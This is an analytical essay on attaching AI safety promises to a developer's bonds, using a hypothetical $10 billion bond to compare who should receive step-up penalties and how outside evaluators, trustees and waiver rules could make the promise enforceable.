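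## Who could receive the penalty under AI safety-linked debt

An AI developer could attach a safety promise to its ordinary borrowing without waiting for insurers to learn how to price AI risks. It would then have to choose who gets paid if it breaks the promise. The possible recipients are much the same as for sustainability-linked debt, but AI developers have unusual lenders, and outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has kept its promise.

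### A $10 billion illustration

Suppose a developer issues a $10 billion, seven-year bond at 6% interest and promises to publish an outside safety assessment before each major release of a new model. The first time it breaks the promise, the interest rate rises by 25 basis points until the bond matures, which adds $25 million a year in interest. The calculations below use this hypothetical bond.

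If the issuer misses the target at the end of the second year, five annual payments remain, totaling $125 million. Discounted at 6%, they are worth about $105 million on that day, or $1.05 per $100 of bonds.

That is very little money for a leading developer. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 2026. At that pace, Anthropic takes in $25 million in a little over three hours. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI* puts OpenAI's revenue at $2 billion a month in spring 2026, or $25 million about every nine hours.

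The penalty might not persuade a developer to wait for its evaluator. If the assessment needed two more weeks, the developer would make more money by releasing the model without it if the early release added more than $7.5 million a day in profit. That is about 4% of Anthropic's average daily revenue. A developer worried about a rival's new model could easily expect to gain more. After the first miss, the developer would also face no further penalty unless the contract charged for each miss separately.

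Changing the recipient can't fix a penalty that is too small. But $25 million a year is a lot of money for most of the organisations that might receive it, so the choice of recipient could affect them much more than it affects the developer.

### Who lends to AI developers

Banks provide the developers' credit lines, and many of them want other business from the same companies. In September 2026 Anthropic was close to agreeing a $15 billion line led by Morgan Stanley, with large roles for Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Citi, according to 财联社's *Anthropic全力冲刺“世纪IPO* (2026) ("Anthropic sprints towards the IPO of the century"). The same four banks were the main underwriters of its planned IPO. Reuters' *Anthropic’s pre-IPO credit facility set to exceed $10 billion, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes banks competing to join the loan in the hope of a role in the IPO. Anthropic had asked the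 most active banks for about $1.25 billion each.

Some of OpenAI's lenders also lend to Anthropic. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support OpenAI's credit line of about $4.7 billion, according to Pulse 2.0. Bank of America, another of OpenAI's lenders, was also hoping to advise on both developers' listings, according to Reuters. Reuters also reported that very large listings can generate hundreds of millions of dollars in fees. A bank holding $1.25 billion of the illustrative bond would receive about $3.1 million a year from the step-up, and would be unlikely to risk a role in a listing by insisting on the payment.

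Suppliers lend to developers too. Rijo reports that the companies selling Anthropic its computing power are also lending it money and buying its shares. Google, one of these suppliers, plans to guarantee some of Anthropic's rent and electricity purchases at a Texas data centre and expects to receive about 20% of the project's equity, according to 李 in *IPO临近“弹药库”加码！Anthropic被曝拟将信贷额度扩大至超百亿美元* ("Anthropic reportedly plans to expand its credit line to more than $10 billion").

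A penalty paid to a third party would work badly under some of these contracts. Interest on Broadcom's notes is added each quarter to what Anthropic owes, rather than paid in cash. If a safety penalty worked the same way, a charity might have to wait for its money until the notes came due. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it published, as American rules allow, and an outside recipient would struggle to enforce a clause it could not read.

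Much of the debt that finances Anthropic's computing is owed by separate companies. TNW's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips* explains that investors pay for chips through such a company, which leases them to Anthropic. Communications Today reports that the buyers of one such company's debt included banks and Athene, the insurance arm of the investment firm Apollo. Another Apollo business provided $800 million of the equity. Since Anthropic pays rent under these deals, a safety penalty would have to be an increase in rent.

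OpenAI has raised larger sums by selling shares. In its spring 2026 funding round, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon sells computing power and Nvidia sells chips. Banks also have an indirect interest. About 20 of them joined an $11.9 billion loan that SoftBank sought for its OpenAI investment, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026).

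A lender that also owns shares in the developer may care little about a step-up. A supplier that held $1 billion of the illustrative bond and $50 billion of the developer's shares would receive $2.5 million a year if the developer missed the target. The same supplier would gain $50 million if releasing the model early raised the share price by 0.1%. It would probably favour the release no matter who received the penalty.

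Insurers and pension funds with no other ties to the developers would behave more like the SLB holders discussed earlier. Rao (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* that bankers have been pressing both companies to win investment-grade credit ratings, so more of these investors may soon be able to lend. They might still not ask for a safety clause. Cape Fear Advisors' *The Price of the Seat* (2026) notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold a 100-year bond in February 2026 without any covenants.

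### Who can tell that the developer has missed

Anyone can check whether an assessment appeared before a release, but only people inside the company may know whether the evaluator tested the model that customers received, or had enough time and access to test it properly. A developer might also describe a large change as a minor update.

Outside evaluators gained much better access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently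 within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Neither company made these agreements to benefit lenders, and the terms would leave gaps in the illustrative bond. The developer might ask for a delay and then release the model anyway. The contract should therefore require the developer to postpone the release too, or count the release as a miss. The evaluator could also cause a delay, and the developer should not have to pay for that if it provided access on time.

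Redactions are a harder problem. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That may be a good reason, but a developer could also publish an assessment with almost no useful information and claim to have kept its promise. To guard against this, the evaluator could give the bond's trustee a full copy in confidence and certify that the redactions did not hide a serious finding.

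The evaluator also needs a reason to report a miss. It gains nothing by telling bondholders, and it may worry about losing access. A holder with 1% of the bonds would gain about $1.05 million from a miss but cannot inspect the developer to find one. The contract could address this by requiring a certificate from the evaluator before each major release. Without the certificate, the trustee would treat the release as a miss unless the developer could show that the evaluator was at fault. This would give the developer a strong reason to let the evaluator finish its work.

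### Seven possible recipients

The three tests set out earlier apply to each recipient: whether the developer really pays, whether the recipient can profit by causing or declaring a miss, and whether anyone with legal standing wants to collect.

#### Bondholders

The developer would pay the penalty to bondholders. As with an ordinary step-up, it would recover the expected cost through a higher issue price. It would recover about $28 million if investors put the chance of missing the year-two target at 30%.

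Together the holders would gain $105 million from a miss. They would lose money if skipping the assessment led to an accident that bankrupted the developer, but that risk may not outweigh the gain. If they expected to lose 60% of their money in a default, or $6 billion, the step-up would offset a 1.75-percentage-point increase in the chance of default. Holders who thought the added risk was smaller than that would prefer the miss. An early release might even make the debt safer by bringing in revenue sooner.

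They have legal standing and a reason to collect, provided they do not have more valuable business with the developer.

#### A foundation that owns part of the developer

The OpenAI Foundation is the most obvious example. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing for the end of 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI put the foundation's stake at about 26%, not counting rights to further shares. Its current stake does not appear to be public. If the foundation bought nothing in the $122 billion round and the $852 billion valuation includes the new money, the round would have reduced its stake from 26% to about 22%.

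With 22% of the shares, the foundation would bear about $5.5 million of each $25 million penalty as an owner and receive the full $25 million as a charity. Its net gain of about $19.5 million a year would in effect come from the other shareholders. That gain is too small to tempt the foundation into causing a miss, since a fall of about 0.01% in the value of its holdings would cancel a year's worth.

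It is more doubtful that the developer would really pay. The foundation controls the company, as IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) ("OpenAI Foundation becomes the largest US charity by assets") notes, so the company would be paying its owner. The foundation has also approved $1 billion of grants in eight months, so the penalty could replace $25 million it would have given away anyway. The foundation also seems unlikely to sue its own company to collect.

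Other charitable shareholders may not be much more independent. Rijo reports that two charities have irrevocably given Anthropic's chief executive the right to vote their shares. The charities could still enforce a debt but might not want a public fight with a company whose shares they own.

#### An independent safety research fund

A fund that does not own shares in the developer or depend on it for donations is a better recipient. The developer loses the money, and the fund can't make the developer release a model without an assessment. The fund would want to collect the penalty, but it would need its own right to sue.

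The fund's weakness is that few organisations work on AI safety, so the evaluator that certifies the developer's releases may also apply to it for research grants. That would give the evaluator an indirect stake in a missed target. The contract should bar the fund from supporting that evaluator for a few years after its last certificate. It should also stop the fund from paying for research that the developer had already agreed to support.

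#### Outside evaluators

Paying the penalty to the evaluator would give it to the outsider who knows most about whether a developer has missed its target, but would also give that outsider a reason to cause a miss. The evaluator in the example could do so by finishing its assessment a day late. It could also insist on another round of tests, and others could not easily tell whether it was being careful or trying to collect the penalty. The $105 million it would receive is far more than it could reasonably charge for the assessment.

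An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays might be too lenient, for fear that a critical report would lose it the next contract. Giving it a share of the penalty would not reliably correct this, because the share would add a reason to be too harsh, and nobody could know which incentive was stronger. A fixed fee, paid in advance through the trustee, would be better.

Sending the money to a different evaluator would help only a little. METR and Apollo Research both work with OpenAI, for example, and each might be reluctant to decide whether the other should receive $25 million a year.

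#### A government body

The penalty would be tiny relative to a national treasury's budget, so the treasury would have no financial reason to want a missed target and little reason to look for one. The money would matter more to a specialist AI agency, but if the agency could also delay releases or set the rules for assessments, it could influence whether the developer owed it money. American federal agencies generally have to pass the money they collect to the Treasury, which reduces both this conflict of interest and their incentive to collect.

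Governments also buy AI services and may want a national company to stay ahead of its foreign rivals, so an official asked to excuse a missed target might have reasons to agree.

#### A fund for people harmed

The penalty could go to a fund for victims, which has no influence over model releases, and the developer would lose the money. But there may be no victims yet when the first payment arrives. People who don't yet know they will be victims can't sue to collect the money, so someone has to act for them.

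The contract should say that payments do not count towards damages the developer might later owe. Otherwise the penalty would only be an early payment of those damages. The contract should also name a use for money that stays unspent for years. If that money were returned to the developer, the penalty would amount to an interest-free loan from the developer.

#### An escrow account for repair work

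In this example, if the missing assessment cost $2 million, one year's penalty would pay for it 12 times over. The developer could then ask to spend the rest on other safety work. Reti and Weil estimate that leading developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, so the developer could easily charge $25 million of work it had already planned to the account, and the penalty would cost it almost nothing.

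It might still be useful to set aside enough of the penalty to pay for the missing assessment and send the rest to another recipient. An assessment completed after the release can't prevent an early accident, but customers can learn from it about a danger that remains.

The table gives the likely results with a sensible contract but no special trustee.

| Recipient | Does the developer really pay? | Can the recipient profit by causing or declaring a miss? | Does anyone with standing want to collect? |
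|---|---|---|---|
| Bondholders | Yes, less a higher issue price | They gain, but have little influence beyond agreeing to waivers | Yes, unless they have other business with the developer |
| Foundation that controls the developer | Only partly | Yes, but the gain is trivial beside its shares | Probably not |
| Independent research fund | Yes | Not if its grants exclude the evaluator | Yes, if it can sue |
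| Outside evaluator | Yes | Yes, by delaying or failing an assessment | Yes |
| Government body | Yes | Only if it also regulates releases | Perhaps, but without much financial reason |
| Fund for people harmed | Yes, if payments do not reduce later damages | No | Only if somebody acts for future victims |
| Escrow for repairs | Hardly, if it covers planned work | The developer benefits from the spending | Nobody, without a fallback recipient |

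### When the penalty is too large for the recipient

The OpenAI Foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to Slashdot, an average of at most about $205,000 each. One year's penalty would equal more than 120 grants of that size. If a research fund that normally raised $10 million a year received the penalty, it would make up 71% of the fund's income that year.

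It might then hire people and sign leases that it could not afford after the bond matured. Its criticism of the developer would also look self-interested, even if the criticism was right. An endowment would reduce both problems. Investing five payments of $25 million and spending 4% of the fund each year would provide $5 million a year indefinitely.

This solution would not work for a penalty large enough to worry the developer. An increase of four percentage points, like the one in Broadcom's notes, would cost $400 million a year, or roughly two days of Anthropic's revenue. After a missed target in year two, the increase would be worth almost $1.7 billion to holders, giving them much more reason to hope for a miss. But few safety organisations could spend $400 million a year well. A contract with a penalty this large could cap what any one recipient gets and send the rest to a public treasury,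 where it would distort fewer decisions.

### Waivers when a rival is about to release

Developers watch one another closely, and one that asked for a waiver would probably set a deadline. Suppose the developer expects to lose $60 million in profit if it waits two weeks for the assessment. It would rather wait than pay a penalty worth $105 million. But it could offer its lenders $20 million to excuse an early release. The lenders would gain $20 million and the developer would be $40 million better off than if it had waited, but the model would be released before anyone had assessed it.

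A dozen banks could agree to a developer's request within a few days, while scattered bondholders would struggle to agree in time. The banks might not charge a fee, because each would want business from the developer's next loan and share sale. The competition among banks that Reuters describes makes refusing riskier, since a bank that refuses can expect the developer to remember.

Existing voting rules would probably not exclude the lenders with the strongest conflicts. American bond law generally disregards votes from companies that control the issuer, but a supplier with a minority stake does not control it. Rijo reports that Amazon has capped its stake in Anthropic at 12%, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes non-voting shares held mainly by business partners. A safety-linked contract would need a broader rule that excluded significant shareholders and suppliers,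 and banks that had worked for the developer in the past year or so.

Some waivers would be reasonable. A developer may need to replace a model quickly because the old one has a dangerous flaw, and waiting for a full assessment could leave customers less safe. The contract could allow this if the evaluator agreed in writing that the replacement was urgent and published its assessment within, say, 30 days.

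### Taking the penalty out of the safety budget

Charging the safety department for failing to get an assessment finished could make another miss more likely. If the developer spent $300 million a year on safety, a $25 million charge would cut that budget by about 8%, and the team could then have fewer people to prepare the next model for assessment.

A company with Anthropic's reserves would not need to cut safety spending to cover the penalty, so any cut would be a choice by managers. Lenders could ask the developer to report its safety spending each year, excluding the penalty. But the developer could easily inflate that figure by relabeling ordinary engineering as safety research, because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more useful. A promise to take the penalty out of executives' bonuses would be easier to check, and the people who decide when to release models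 would pay it.

Sending the money to a research fund would replace some of the lost safety spending, but it would pay for a different kind of work. Outside researchers can study questions that the developer would prefer to avoid, but they usually can't fix a model before its release. If the developer cut $25 million from its own safety work and the fund spent the same amount on outside research, total safety spending would be unchanged, but the developer's next release could still be more dangerous.

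### A bond that pays its holders

Two complete versions of the illustrative bond combine these choices. In both, the evaluator has employee-like access, earns a fixed fee and sends the trustee a certificate before each major release. Lenders with conflicts of interest cannot vote in either version.

In the first version, bondholders receive the $25 million a year. The trustee acts for them, as in an ordinary bond. Holders of two-thirds of the eligible bonds must agree to change the promise or excuse a miss, and the developer must publish any payment it makes for their consent. Holders who disagree with the trustee about a certificate can ask an independent expert to decide.

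Investors and their lawyers would already be familiar with most of this. The price would also serve as a forecast of whether the developer would keep its promise. If the developer missed its target, thousands of investors might want the penalty money, and some could afford a long dispute.

Holders could still sell a waiver before the release. Publishing the payment would embarrass both sides, but it would not let anyone else refuse the waiver. Holders would also have no money at stake in the quality of the assessments beyond the step-up, so wanting it would be their only reason to complain if the evaluator certified a superficial assessment.

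### A bond that pays an independent fund

In the second version, the paying agent collects the $25 million with the interest and sends it to a research endowment. Holders receive 6% whether or not the target is met. A separate trustee acts only for the endowment and has the right to sue and to veto any waiver.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a partial model for this trustee. It is meant to be an independent body whose members have no financial interest in the company, and it generally elects and removes a majority of the directors through shares that carry no economic rights. The trust should not enforce the bond's terms itself, because it helps choose the board that would be asking for a waiver. But it shows that a developer will sometimes give real power to people who can't profit from using it.

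It also shows how limited such power can be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he regards the trust as a good body for governance but not for AI safety. The bond's trustee would need more secure terms. Neither the developer nor its lenders could remove the trustee without a court's approval, and the trustee would need access to technical advice. The developer would also set aside perhaps $2 million at the start for legal costs, because a trustee with no money cannot credibly threaten to sue.

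A veto should not prevent the developer from updating its promise for seven years. Methods for testing AI models change quickly, and an assessment that was thorough when the developer issued the bond could be useless by the time the bond matures. The trustee could approve a replacement assessment that is at least as demanding, and an independent expert would decide if the trustee does not answer within 30 days. The trustee should not be able to charge for agreeing.

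This version costs the developer more, mainly because the developer gives up the $28 million that investors might have paid for the chance of a step-up. A trustee charging $500,000 a year would add only half a basis point to the cost of borrowing.

| | Paying holders | Paying the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to holders from a year-two miss | $105 million | None |
| Who can refuse a waiver | Eligible holders | Eligible holders and the fund's trustee |
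| Who would pay for a dispute | Holders | The trustee, from the $2 million reserve |
| Developer's expected cost at issue, at a 30% chance of a miss | About zero after the higher issue price | About $28 million, plus the trustee's fees |
| Most likely failure | Holders sell a waiver | The trustee is weak or too close to the developer |

### When each version is better

Paying holders makes sense for a public bond spread among many insurers and pension funds that have no other business with the developer. It would be hard to gather them quickly to agree to a waiver, and each would gain little from a miss because they would split the $25 million a year. Paying holders also works better when outsiders can easily check whether the developer kept its promise. For example, they can easily check whether it published an assessment, but not how good the assessment is.

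Paying the fund is better when the lenders are suppliers, shareholders or banks hoping to work on a stock market listing. Most of the large lenders named above belong to one of these groups. They may excuse a miss to protect interests worth far more to them than a step-up, so paying them the penalty would do little to make them enforce the target. Excluding them from votes would not be enough if they held nearly all the debt, because hardly anyone would be left to vote.

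The fund version also becomes more attractive as the penalty grows. Holders' interest in a miss is a modest problem at 25 basis points, but at 400 they could profit from paying lobbyists or from lending more cheaply to a developer that seemed likely to skip an assessment. A larger penalty would also justify the cost of a better trustee.

But the fund version depends heavily on that trustee. If the developer could replace the trustee, or the evaluator could not report to it, lenders could excuse a miss without losing any money. It would then be better to pay the holders, who would at least have a reason to object.
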